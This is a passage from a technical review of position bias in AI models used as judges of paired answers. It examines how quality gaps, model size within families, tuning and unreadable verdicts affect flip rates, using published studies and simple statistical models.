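Shi and colleagues studied the effect of quality on a much larger scale. The final version of their paper, published in December 2025, covers 15 judges and more than 150,000 judgments. Besides the MT-Bench comparisons with Vicuna-13B, each judge compared ten models' work with a human solution on 14 DevBench software tasks, with eight questions per task. The candidates range from weak to strong, so both benchmarks mix near ties with clear differences. This mix may be one reason GPT-4's consistency on MT-Bench was 82% in this study, compared with 65% on the near ties that Zheng and colleagues used.

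At a temperature of 1, most capable judges had a repetition stability above 0.85, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B reached at least 0.95 on both benchmarks. Shi and colleagues conclude that the position bias of capable judges is not due to chance.

That conclusion is safer for some judges than for others. On MT-Bench, Gemini-1.5-flash always repeated its verdict but still flipped on 33% of pairs, so none of its flips look random. Claude-3-Haiku had a stability of 0.89. If it had two options, this implies that two identical runs disagree about 22% of the time. It flipped on 43% of pairs, so chance could explain around half of its flips. The number of options is unclear because Shi and colleagues report two for MT-Bench and three for DevBench in their main text, but the reverse in an appendix.

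To measure how far apart two models are, Shi and colleagues calculate an overall win rate from the judge's verdicts. A win in both orders counts as one, and a tie or a flip counts as half. The quality gap is how far this win rate is from one half. They find that consistency rises with the gap for each judge on both benchmarks. In a regression on the MT-Bench data, leaving out the quality gap increased the unexplained variation in consistency by 25%, about as much as leaving out the judge's identity. On DevBench, leaving out the gap increased it by about 24%, while the judge's identity mattered far more. Prompt length had almost no effect.

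Part of this relationship is built into the definition. Let $w$ be the share of pairs that a candidate wins in both orders, $l$ the share it loses in both, $t$ the share of consistent ties and $f$ the share of flips. The four shares add up to one, and the quality gap is

$$\delta = \left|w+\frac{t+f}{2}-\frac{1}{2}\right| = \frac{|w-l|}{2}.$$

Position consistency is $w+l+t$, which is never smaller than $|w-l|$, so it must be at least $2\delta$. Whatever the answers are like, a gap of 0.4 guarantees a consistency of at least 80%, and the largest possible gap, 0.5, guarantees 100%.

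Flips also shrink the measured gap. Suppose one model's answers are better on every question, and a judge picks the better answer whenever it doesn't flip. The measured gap is 0.45 if the judge flips on 10% of the pairs, but only 0.25 if it flips on half of them. If a graph pools several judges, many of the points with small gaps and low consistency will come from the less reliable ones.

A gap of zero doesn't determine how consistent the judge is. If a model clearly wins half its comparisons and clearly loses the other half, its gap is zero but the judge's consistency is 100%. The low consistency that Shi and colleagues observe near zero is therefore an empirical result, though it can't show how much of the inconsistency comes from close answers rather than an unreliable judge. Separating these causes more cleanly requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

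### A quality gap taken from human ratings

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) used texts that people had already rated. One set contains 200 English school texts from the CLEAR corpus. Teachers had compared these in pairs and picked the text in each pair that students would understand more easily. The other contains 200 student essays from ASAP 2.0, which human raters had graded from 1 to 6. Six recent small and mid-sized models judged pairs of these texts in both orders. The table gives flip rates for the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in human ratings and the quarter with the largest.

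| Judge | CLEAR, close | CLEAR, far | ASAP, close | ASAP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 28% | 10% | 26% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34% | 4% | 38% | 16% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 30% | 8% | 35% | 6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 27% | 3% | 23% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 91% | 54% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 4% | 22% | 5% |

Every judge flipped more often on pairs of similar quality, in both sets of texts, so the effect of quality is not just a result of how Shi and colleagues define the quality gap.

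The table also shows that judges with similar average flip rates can differ on particular kinds of pairs. On CLEAR, GPT-5.4-nano flipped on 22% of all pairs and the higher-tier GPT-5.4-mini on 20%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4-nano flipped more than twice as often on far pairs, but GPT-5.4-mini flipped more often on close pairs, so their overall rates were similar.

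Brocai and Becker argue that flips on close pairs matter much less than flips on far ones. Their argument uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and sets the probability that it beats text $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

When two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, so either verdict fits the model about equally well. When they differ by 3, the better one wins 95% of the time, so a verdict for the weaker text is strong evidence of an error. Such an error also damages a ranking more than an error on a near tie.

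Their results fit this account. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, consistency on far pairs correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge reproduced the human ranking. For close pairs the correlation was 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B flipped on 78% of all CLEAR pairs, always towards the first text, yet its ranking correlated with the human ranking nearly as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did (0.68 against 0.69).

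Data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models, show something similar. In a sample of about 3,000 votes, Zheng and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties and looked at the cases where both judge and user picked a winner. GPT-4 agreed with users on 87% of 1,944 such votes, and GPT-3.5 on 83% of 1,567. GPT-3.5 gave many more tied or inconsistent verdicts, but its remaining verdicts matched users' votes nearly as often as GPT-4's did.

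This result is only partly reassuring, because the 12 data points come from just six judges and both text sets come from education. Brocai and Becker also ran every pair in both orders, so a preference for one position largely cancelled out in the ranking. It would not cancel out if the stronger text always came first. They accept that close pairs will matter more for leaderboards where the best models perform almost equally. People are likely to want a good judge for such leaderboards.

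### A simple model of the offset

In the introductory model, a verdict flips when the quality difference $|d|$ is smaller than the offset $|b|$, the bonus for one position. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from any real judge. If $d$ varies across pairs with a normal distribution centred on zero and a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma$, the flip rate is

$$P(|d|<|b|)=2\Phi\!\left(\frac{|b|}{\sigma}\right)-1,$$

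where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An offset one tenth as large as the spread gives a flip rate of about 8%. An offset half as large gives 38%, and one equal to the spread gives 68%.

A larger judge could flip its verdict less often because its offset is smaller or because it discriminates more sharply between answers, which increases the spread $\sigma$. The table starts from an offset of 0.5 and a spread of 1.

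| | Spread of 1 | Spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offset of 0.5 | 38% | 20% |
| Offset of 0.25 | 20% | 10% |

In this model, the verdicts depend only on the ratio of the offset to the spread, so no swap test, however many pairs it includes, can distinguish halving the offset from doubling the spread. The spread also depends on the test set, so replacing near ties with clear differences increases $\sigma$ and lowers the flip rate without any change in the judge.

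Under the model, all of a judge's flips should favour the same position. This is almost exactly right for the weaker judges that Zheng and colleagues tested on near ties. All 60 of Claude-v1's flips went towards the first answer, as did 40 of GPT-3.5's 41. GPT-4 had 24 flips towards the first answer and four towards the second, a mix that a constant offset can't produce without some randomness.

The offset also changes with the task. In Brocai and Becker's study, 97% of GPT-5.4-mini's flips favoured the first text on CLEAR, while 97% favoured the second text on ASAP. Both Ministral models reversed in the same way. A value of $b$ therefore describes a judge on a particular task and prompt, and an offset measured on school texts may have the wrong sign for essays.

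### Fitted models with an order term

Researchers can estimate an offset from real verdicts by adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this for each judge $k$ separately:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=s_{ki}-s_{kj}+a\,b_k$$

$p$ is the probability that the judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$, the values $s$ are the judge's scores for the answers, and $a$ is 1 if answer $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second. A positive $b_k$ means the judge favors whichever answer comes first. The fitted model has the same structure as the offset model, but its verdicts are probabilistic instead of certain. This randomness provides a fixed unit, so the offset and the spread of the scores can be estimated separately. To fit models of this kind, the researchers collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, covering both answer orders.

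The estimate also depends on the design of the comparisons. If every candidate always appears first against the same baseline, a strong preference for the first position is indistinguishable from a weak baseline. Cai and colleagues prove that showing at least one pair in both orders solves this problem, as long as the comparisons link all the answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) also relies on changes of order within a pair to estimate a constant position term, but finds that correcting for bias can make the results worse. In its simulation of a judge with no bias, a model with bias terms recovered 79% of the top answers, compared with 86% for a model without them.

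Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) fitted a related model to MT-Bench data in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* and estimated a position term of −0.165, which means the first of two equally good answers would win about 46% of the time. They describe the bias as confirmed, although their printed 95% interval, −0.253 to +0.076, includes zero. The plus sign is probably a misprint, since −0.165 is almost exactly halfway between −0.253 and −0.076, and the corrected interval would exclude zero.

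Even so, this is weak evidence about any one judge. The position term varied across judges with a standard deviation of 0.337, twice the size of the average, so some judges probably favoured the first answer. Claude-v1's answers also appeared second far more often than first, while LLaMA-13B's appeared first far more often than second. This makes it harder to separate the effect of position from the strength of these models than if each pair had been compared in both orders.

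### Verdicts on a true tie

If two answers are equally good and the prompt allows ties, a judge should declare a tie in both orders. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, counts a judge as stable if it reverses its A and B verdicts and keeps its ties when the answers are swapped. The eight judges tested failed to do this 31% of the time on average, and the best failed 24% of the time.

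Zheng and colleagues found that their judges always declared a tie when the two answers were identical, but small differences in content are apparently enough to make a judge pick a winner. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared two methods on the same pairs. When the judge scored each answer separately, 59.8% of pairs tied, but when it compared the answers directly, only 3.9% did.

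Equal scores are not enough to establish that a pair is a near tie. Yagubyan treats decisive verdicts on answers with nearly equal scores as a warning sign, but such verdicts can also reflect real differences. In the study of separate scores, the judge used only about 20 distinct values, and many of the resulting ties were between answers that differed in quality. Direct comparison raised the effective rate of picking the better answer from 60.5% to 80.6%.

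If the prompt doesn't allow ties, the flip rate depends on how the judge breaks them.

| Behaviour on true ties | Flip rate | Net position preference |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the first answer every time | 100% | 0.5 |
| Picks at random in each run | 50% | 0 |
| Picks the longer answer every time | 0% | 0 |

The judge with the lowest flip rate isn't the best of these judges, because it only replaces one arbitrary rule, position, with another, length. An unbiased judge that picks at random treats both answers fairly, but it looks worse because its flip rate is higher.

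Flip rates also respond weakly to bias on near ties. In the fitted model with an order term, a judge with $b=0$ flips on half of all true ties. A judge with $b=1$ has a strong bias, picking the first answer 73% of the time, but its flip rate is only 61%. Its net position preference is 0.23, compared with 0 for the judge with $b=0$. Net preference is therefore a better measure of a constant bias than the flip rate when judges must choose between near ties, and a difference of a few points in flip rates is hard to interpret.

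### Near ties and hard pairs

A hard pair has a clearly better answer that is difficult to identify. One of the maths questions that Zheng and colleagues used asks how many integers satisfy $|x+5|<10$. One assistant gave the correct answer, 19, and the other worked through the steps and got 20. As the judge, GPT-4 copied the faulty working and chose the wrong answer, although it answered correctly when asked the question alone. This pair is not a near tie if the user wants the right number, because only one answer is correct.

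Near ties and hard pairs can produce the same flip rate, but a flip on a hard pair means one of the two verdicts must be wrong, while on a near tie neither verdict is much of a mistake. This matters when comparing model sizes because a more capable judge may be able to spot the error in a hard pair, but a true tie has no better answer to find.

Consistency is a poor guide to accuracy on hard pairs, because a judge that makes the same error in both orders still gives consistent verdicts. Consistency on maths questions was 86%, but in a separate test of ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 with the default prompt accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 runs.

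A judge's stated confidence doesn't separate the two kinds of pair either. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages to which people had given different relevance grades. The models still produced no consistent winner for roughly 24% to 45% of the pairs. In about three quarters of these cases, the model gave contradictory preferences in the two orders, with confidence above 0.95 each time. If those confidences are read as probabilities in the fitted model, the offset must be at least 2.9, many times the average that Katoch and colleagues estimate for MT-Bench. High confidence in both directions points to a large effect of order, whereas low confidence would have suggested that the model rated the passages about equally.

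Shi and colleagues suggest using disagreement between judges to find difficult cases. In more than half of the MT-Bench comparisons, at least 80% of the judges agreed, and in fewer than 2% there was no majority. Evaluators can easily use disagreement to find pairs that are likely to flip, but they need other information to tell near ties from hard pairs, since judges may disagree about both. An answer key can identify hard pairs in maths or coding, and benchmarks such as JudgeBench collect pairs with one objectively correct answer. For writing, human ratings are the obvious choice, although Brocai and Becker note that nobody has systematically checked how well disagreement between raters tracks the gap in quality.

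A swap test on clear differences alone can miss a bias that affects near ties. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own swap test, which compared answers from Flash and Flash-Lite, two tiers of Google's Gemini models. The main comparisons, which included near ties, always showed the reference answer first, so a position preference could have shifted the win rates. The paper recommends swapping a handful of near ties, because swapping the whole benchmark would roughly double the cost of judging. A handful can reveal a strong preference, since ten random flips would all go towards the same position only about 1 time in 500. But ten pairs are far too few to estimate a flip rate or to show that one judge has a lower rate than another.

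## Comparing sizes within one model family

Two judges given the same pairs of answers can differ in much more than size. In a preliminary test for *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three models compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders.

| Judge | Developer | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | Meta | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Alibaba | 44.4% |
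| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | Google | 25.3% |

Qwen3-4B has half as many parameters as Llama3-8B, but its flip rate was 32 points lower. Qwen3-4B is also newer and comes from a different developer, so this test can't show whether a model's generation matters more than its size. It does show that parameter count is an unreliable guide to flip rate when the judges come from different families.

### What a family holds constant

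Models in one family usually share a developer, release period, basic design and most of their training method. Training judges of different sizes on exactly the same data would be a cleaner test of size, but researchers mostly have to use the models that developers release, so comparing sizes within a family is the closest available substitute.

Models in the same family can differ in more than size. A developer may train its small and large models on different amounts of text or tune them differently. It may also train the small model to imitate the large one, which is called distillation. The small model could then pick up the large one's habits, including its position bias, and the comparison would understate the effect of size. Some families also include both mixture-of-experts and conventional ("dense") models.

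Models in the same family can also reach different verdicts. Shi and colleagues measured how often two judges gave the same verdict on the same comparison. Llama 3.1 405B agreed closely with Llama 3.3 70B and with OpenAI's GPT models, but much less with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from the same release.

### A steep fall, then a small one

Lee and colleagues come close to a clean comparison of three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, Extra-Small (XS), Small (S) and Large (L). All three had been instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning. Each model compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, following the same detailed instructions and writing out its reasons before giving a verdict. The researchers generated the reasons at temperature zero and took whichever of "1" and "2" had the higher probability as the verdict, so random sampling should contribute almost nothing to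 the flips. They also kept only pairs on which a human annotator had strongly preferred one summary, which removes most near ties.

The prompt had no tie option, so their measure, "same position preferred", equals the flip rate. The table also includes P(first), calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Flip rate | Flips towards first | P(first) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
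| PaLM 2 XS | 56% | 1% | 0.23 | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2 S | 21% | 9% | 0.41 | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 L | 18% | 94% | 0.58 | 78.0% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that position bias falls as models get larger, and suggest that more capable models pay more attention to the content of the answers. Their figures support the first claim, but 35 of the 38 points of improvement come between XS and S. The remaining 3-point gap between S and L is small but probably real, since with 3,000 to 4,000 pairs it is about three standard errors.

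It is unclear whether this is a plateau, because Lee and colleagues give no parameter counts for the models. If S is many times larger than XS, and L only a few times larger than S, a steady effect of size could produce the same numbers.

The direction of the flips makes the pattern harder to interpret. XS and S favoured the second summary, while L favoured the first. P(first) rose by similar amounts at each step, from 0.23 for XS to 0.41 for S and 0.58 for L. S and L were almost equally far from the neutral point of 0.5, but on opposite sides. The flip rate ignores direction, so it was almost the same for both. Three models are too few to predict what a fourth would do, but a further rise in P(first) could make an even larger model flip more often.

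Accuracy improved more evenly than consistency. Agreement with human preferences rose by 11 points from XS to S and by another 4 from S to L. On this task, L's accuracy is therefore a better reason to choose it over S than its consistency is.

### Larger models that leaned further to one side

In *LLM Comparative Assessment*, Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023) concluded instead that larger models appeared more susceptible to position bias. They tested Google's instruction-tuned Flan-T5 at 3 and 11 billion parameters and Meta's Llama-2-chat at 7 and 13 billion.

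Their main test used SummEval, a benchmark with 100 passages and 16 machine-written summaries of each. People had rated the summaries for coherence, consistency with the passage, fluency and relevance. The models compared every pair of summaries in both orders on each quality, for 240 comparisons per passage per quality. A model's verdict was whichever of "Summary A" and "Summary B" it gave the higher probability. The researchers used two short prompts. The main difference is that prompt 2 labels the passage and asks for a judgment "relative to the passage".

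The table shows P(first), where 0.50 is neutral. The paper's own table labels the larger Flan-T5 model as 7B, but its list of models and its other tables give 11B.

| Judge | Prompt | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 2 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
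| Flan-T5 11B | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 1 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 1 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 2 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 2 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

For Flan-T5, the larger model's P(first) is further from 0.50 in all eight comparisons. For Llama-2-chat, this is true in six of eight, the exceptions being consistency and relevance with prompt 1. The claim holds in 14 of 16 comparisons, although the evidence for Llama depends heavily on the prompt. Changing the prompt moved the 7B model's P(first) by 0.22 to 0.39, enough to reverse its preferred position on two of the four qualities. The same change moved the 13B model's P(first) by at most 0.07, and that model leaned strongly towards the second summary with both prompts.

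The trend is weaker outside SummEval. For dialogue, podcast summaries and descriptions generated from structured data, the larger model was further from 0.50 in 22 of 30 comparisons. The clearest exceptions came from a task that asked which description better matched the meaning of the data. The small models picked the first description 85% to 98% of the time, and the large models 29% to 56%. The small models' accuracies were near chance, at 52% and 48%, while the large models reached 70% and 67%. When a task is too difficult for the smaller judge, the larger one may be less biased because it can tell the answers apart.

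These figures measure net position preference instead of flips, so they don't directly contradict the PaLM 2 result. A larger model could flip less often and still have a stronger net preference for one position.

The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Net preference also fell with size in PaLM 2, from 0.27 for XS to 0.09 for S and 0.08 for L. Without a tie option, the flip rate must be at least twice the net preference, so Flan-T5 11B flipped on at least 74% of fluency pairs with prompt 1, and on at least 48% of pairs for every quality and prompt in the table.

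Accuracy also sets an upper limit on how often a judge flipped. A flipped pair always produces one right verdict and one wrong one, so a judge with 68.2% accuracy, like Flan-T5 3B on fluency, can't have flipped on more than 64% of pairs. This limit covers only the pairs that people rated differently, so the comparison isn't strict, but the larger Flan-T5 probably flipped more often on fluency.

A strong preference for one position can also make a better judge look less accurate. Liusie and colleagues shifted each model's decision threshold until it chose each position half the time. On the dialogue dataset, Flan-T5 11B was less accurate than Flan-T5 3B on three of four qualities before this correction and more accurate on all four after it. In the offset model's terms, the larger judge distinguished better between answers but had a much larger offset. On SummEval, the correction raised the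 11B model's accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but the 11B model remained less accurate than the 3B model.

Flan-T5 also helps test the theory that causal attention produces position bias. Its encoder reads the whole prompt in both directions, so each summary can attend to the other. The model's strong preference for the second summary must have another cause, such as the position encoding or a preference for the label "Summary B".

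### The benchmark affects which step helps

Shi and colleagues report results for more than one size or tier in five model families. The table shows flip rates, converted from position consistency, for four of them, with the share of failed judgments in brackets. For Claude and Gemini, the comparison is between product tiers.

| Judge | MT-Bench flips (errors) | DevBench flips (errors) |
|---|---|---|
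| Claude-3-Haiku | 43% (0%) | 77% (0%) |
| Claude-3-Sonnet | 41% (1%) | 29% (0%) |
| Claude-3-Opus | 30% (0%) | 31% (0%) |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 33% (0%) | 8%, invalid (96%) |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 38% (3%) | 16% (13%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% (25%) | 53% (0%) |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 23% (2%) | 21% (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% (0%) | 46% (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23% (0%) | 19% (0%) |

Qwen2.5 provides the cleanest evidence that size reduces position bias. Both parameter counts are public, neither model failed to give verdicts, and the larger model flipped about half as often or less on each benchmark. Nearly all of the smaller model's flips on DevBench favored the first answer. The larger model's flips were much more balanced.

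One benchmark isn't enough to locate a size threshold, because the three Claude models improved at different steps on DevBench and MT-Bench. On DevBench, moving from Haiku to Sonnet cut the flip rate by 48 points, and moving from Sonnet to Opus made no real difference. On MT-Bench, Haiku and Sonnet were about equal, and only Opus did better.

Google's higher-tier model did worse than its lower-tier model on MT-Bench, flipping on 38% of pairs compared with 33%. With a correlation of 0.1 between flips on the same question, the difference has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. The two models can't be compared on DevBench because Gemini-1.5-flash has no valid result there.

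Errors also distort the comparison between the two Llama models. The 8B model's 31% flip rate on MT-Bench covers only the verdicts it gave. If the failures were spread evenly, about 52% of all its comparisons produced a readable and consistent result, compared with about 75% for the 405B model. That gap is 23 points, while the flip rates differ by only 8. Llama 3.3 70B, a newer and much smaller model, flipped less often than the 405B model on both benchmarks.

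Larger models may do better partly because their verdicts are less random. To account for this, the table shows the flip rate minus repeat disagreement, which is estimated from repetition stability assuming two options.

| Judge and benchmark | Flip rate | Estimated repeat disagreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3-Haiku, MT-Bench | 43% | 22% | 21 points |
| Claude-3-Sonnet, MT-Bench | 41% | 14% | 27 points |
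| Claude-3-Opus, MT-Bench | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DevBench | 46% | 14% | 32 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B, DevBench | 19% | 14% | 5 points |

On MT-Bench, Opus's flip rate was 13 percentage points lower than Haiku's, but its repeat disagreement was lower by nearly as much, so order seems to have affected the two models about equally. For Qwen2.5 on DevBench, both sizes were equally repeatable, and the flip rate fell because order had less effect.

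These estimates are rough because the number of options is uncertain and Shi and colleagues measured stability on only three questions per task. Still, flip rates can improve by similar amounts in two families for different reasons, and only Qwen2.5's improvement looks like a reduction in position bias.

### Total and active parameters

Feng and colleagues designed a larger benchmark, SAGE, which doesn't need human labels because it tests whether a judge's verdicts agree with each other. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders and may declare ties. Their "intra-pair instability" is the flip rate, with half-flips counted as full flips.

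The benchmark has two versions. In SAGE-Easy, the six answers come from six models ranging from Gemini-2.5-Pro to Llama-3.2-1B. In SAGE-Hard, all six come from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so the set probably contains many near ties as well as some hard pairs. A separate reward model gave the answers in SAGE-Hard more similar scores, and people took 42% longer to compare them.

Three of the judges were instruction-tuned Qwen3 models from the same release. The 4B model is dense and the other two use a mixture of experts.

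| Judge | Total parameters | Active parameters | SAGE-Easy flips | SAGE-Hard flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 16.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.8% | 33.1% |

The flip rate rises and then falls as total parameters increase, but it falls steadily on both versions as active parameters increase, because the 30B model uses fewer parameters per token than the 4B model. This suggests that active parameters may better predict a judge's flip rate, although three models in a random order would show a steady decline one time in six.

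The 30B model flipped more often than the 4B model at all five temperatures that Feng and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.9, but the size of the gap depended on the prompt. In the main test, which asked for an explanation before the verdict, the flip rate on SAGE-Hard was about 39% for the 4B model and 41% for the 30B model. When the researchers asked for the verdict alone, the 4B model's rate stayed at about 39%, but the 30B model's rose to 65%.

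The 235B model had a lower flip rate than the 4B model in all five subject categories of both versions. The reduction was modest for a model with 59 times as many parameters, at about 3 points on the easy pairs and 6 on the hard ones. The largest drop was on hard maths pairs, from 38% to 26%, while the rate in the "focus" category fell only from 43% to 42%. The gain may have been larger in maths because maths answers can contain errors for a better judge to find.

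Google's Gemini 2.5 models show the same small advantage for the higher tier. Pro flips about 2 points less often than Flash on both versions.

### More flips on close answers

A larger model can be more consistent on clear differences and less consistent on close ones. Feng and colleagues found this with two dense models, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also tested M-Prometheus and JudgeLRM, two kinds of specialised judge that other researchers had trained from these models. Each kind comes in both sizes, so the smaller and larger versions can be compared after similar judge training.

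| Judge | SAGE-Easy, 3B | SAGE-Easy, 7B | SAGE-Hard, 3B | SAGE-Hard, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 53.0% | 42.9% | 68.7% | 81.5% |
| M-Prometheus | 24.5% | 21.3% | 49.0% | 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM | 51.5% | 36.9% | 75.7% | 64.3% |

The 7B version did better on easy pairs in all three rows but worse on hard pairs in two of them. The reversal for Qwen2.5 is not due to one subject, because the 7B model had the lower flip rate in all five categories of SAGE-Easy and the higher flip rate in all five categories of SAGE-Hard.

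The 3B model's lower flip rate doesn't necessarily make it the better judge of close answers, because a judge can reach a moderate flip rate by guessing. A judge that picks A, B or a tie with equal probability would flip two thirds of the time, the highest rate chance alone can produce. The 3B model's 68.7% is close to that figure. The 7B model's 81.5% is well above it, so order must have influenced many of its verdicts.

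One possible explanation is that the 3B model often chose at random when the answers were close, while the 7B model tended to choose the same position. The larger model would then give more consistent verdicts on repeated runs but flip more often when the answers were swapped. Feng and colleagues don't report repeat disagreement for these two models, so this is a guess.

Shi and colleagues also tested the same 7B model, which flipped on 45% and 46% of pairs in their two benchmarks, close to its 43% on SAGE-Easy. Both benchmarks mix strong and weak candidates, as SAGE-Easy does. All three figures are far below the model's 82% on answers from a single source, so someone who wants to rank several samples from the same model, as in some kinds of reinforcement learning, needs to test the judge on that kind of pair.

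### A threshold, a steady decline, or neither

If size had the same effect in every family, each doubling of parameters would cut the flip rate by a similar proportion. The table shows the average cut per doubling for five families. The Gemma and Ministral figures come from Brocai and Becker's comparisons of school texts and cover only pairs that people had rated as close.

| Family | Pairs | Flip rates | Average cut per doubling |
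|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 4B to 12B | CLEAR, close | 91% to 43% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | DevBench | 46% to 19% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | DevBench | 53% to 21% | 15% |
| Ministral-3, 3B to 14B | CLEAR, close | 30% to 27% | 5% |
| Qwen3, 4B to 235B (total) | SAGE-Hard | 38.8% to 33.1% | 3% |

The cuts differ by a factor of more than ten, so no single rate of decline fits all these families. The largest cuts are in families whose small model flipped on about half its pairs or more, while Ministral and Qwen3 started lower and improved little. Counting only Qwen3's active parameters raises its cut to just 6%.

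Most of these comparisons have just two sizes, and two points aren't enough to distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop. Families with three or more sizes are more informative, but their patterns differ. PaLM 2 improved sharply with size at first and then barely at all. Claude 3 did the same on DevBench but the reverse on MT-Bench. Qwen3 improved steadily on SAGE only if size is measured by active parameters.

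Li and colleagues tested a wider range of Qwen3 models, from 1.7B to 235B, without reasoning mode. Position bias fell steeply among the smallest models and then showed no steady decline. The models answered multiple-choice questions, which require finding the correct option rather than comparing the quality of two answers, so the results make a similar pattern in judges more plausible but don't confirm it.

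A plateau in percentage points can also be misleading. In the offset model, halving the offset three times in a row can lower the flip rate from 68% to 38%, 20% and then 10%. Each halving is the same proportional improvement, but the first lowers the flip rate by 30 points and the last by only 10. This effect could explain some of the flattening in these studies, but not all of it in PaLM 2. Under the offset model, PaLM 2's flip rates of 56%, 21% and 18% correspond to offsets of 0.77, 0.27 and 0.23 times the spread, so the first step cut the offset by about two thirds and the second by only about a seventh.

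The data therefore best support a pattern in which moving up from a weak small judge often brings a large improvement, while moving up from one that is already fairly consistent brings a small and irregular one. They don't support a common threshold or a steady decline. The size at which a judge stops being weak depends on the family and the task, so no single parameter count marks it. On the close CLEAR pairs, Ministral-3-3B flipped less often than Gemma-3-12B, a model four times its size, but on the close pairs of student essays it flipped more often.

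## Separating the effect of tuning from the effect of size

A weakly tuned model can fail as a judge even if it can tell a good answer from a bad one. It may ignore the instruction to disregard order, default to one answer letter, or write something that a script can't read as a verdict. If a developer tunes its small models less thoroughly than its large ones, comparing them will make the effect of tuning look like an effect of size.

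Differences in how well judges obey the prompt's warning about position bias probably matter least. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 was almost as consistent with a short prompt that omitted the warning, so obeying it can't explain much of GPT-4's advantage over weaker judges.

### How unreadable verdicts change a flip rate

Suppose a judge without a tie option compares 60 pairs with a clear winner and 40 near ties. It flips on 10% of the clear pairs and half of the near ties, which makes 26 flips in 100 pairs. Now suppose it responds to half of the near ties by writing that both answers are good instead of giving a letter. If the researcher drops those 20 pairs, about 16 flips remain in 80 pairs. The flip rate falls from 26% to 20%, so the judge looks more consistent even though it has become less useful.

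Shi and colleagues leave failed judgments out in this way, whereas Zheng and colleagues keep them in the total. If a share $e$ of the pairs has no readable result, and the judge flips on a share $f$ of the rest, its flip rate on all pairs could be anywhere from $(1-e)f$ to $(1-e)f+e$. The table applies these limits to four results from Shi and colleagues.

| Judge and benchmark | Failed | Flip rate on readable pairs | Possible range on all pairs |
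|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 25% | 31% | 23% to 48% |
| Llama-3.1-405B, MT-Bench | 2% | 23% | 23% to 25% |
| Gemini-1.5-pro, DevBench | 13% | 16% | 14% to 27% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash, DevBench | 96% | 8% | 0.3% to 96% |

The true gap between the 8B Llama model and the 405B model could be anywhere from 0 to 25 points, though it would be 0 only if the 8B model had been consistent on every pair it failed to judge, which is unlikely. The published figure for Gemini-1.5-flash is based on about 45 readable pairs out of 1,120, of which around four flipped.

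These limits assume that the error rate counts pairs. If it counts single verdicts, and a quarter of the 8B model's verdicts failed independently, only 56% of its pairs would have two readable verdicts. The range would then be 17% to 61%.

Runs that produce no readable verdict also lower repetition stability, which is meant to measure how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance. Gemini-1.5-flash has a stability of 0.04 on DevBench, but three readable verdicts with at most three options can't score below 0.33, so failed runs must count against stability. The 8B model's stability on MT-Bench was 0.75, equal to its share of readable judgments, so its low score may reflect missing verdicts rather than random ones.

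The error rate doesn't measure tuning alone, because Shi and colleagues count prompts that exceed a model's context window (the maximum length of text it can process) as errors, along with verdicts in the wrong format. A model can also have errors on only one of the two benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B had none on DevBench, and Gemini-1.5-flash had none on MT-Bench.

### Readable verdicts that follow position

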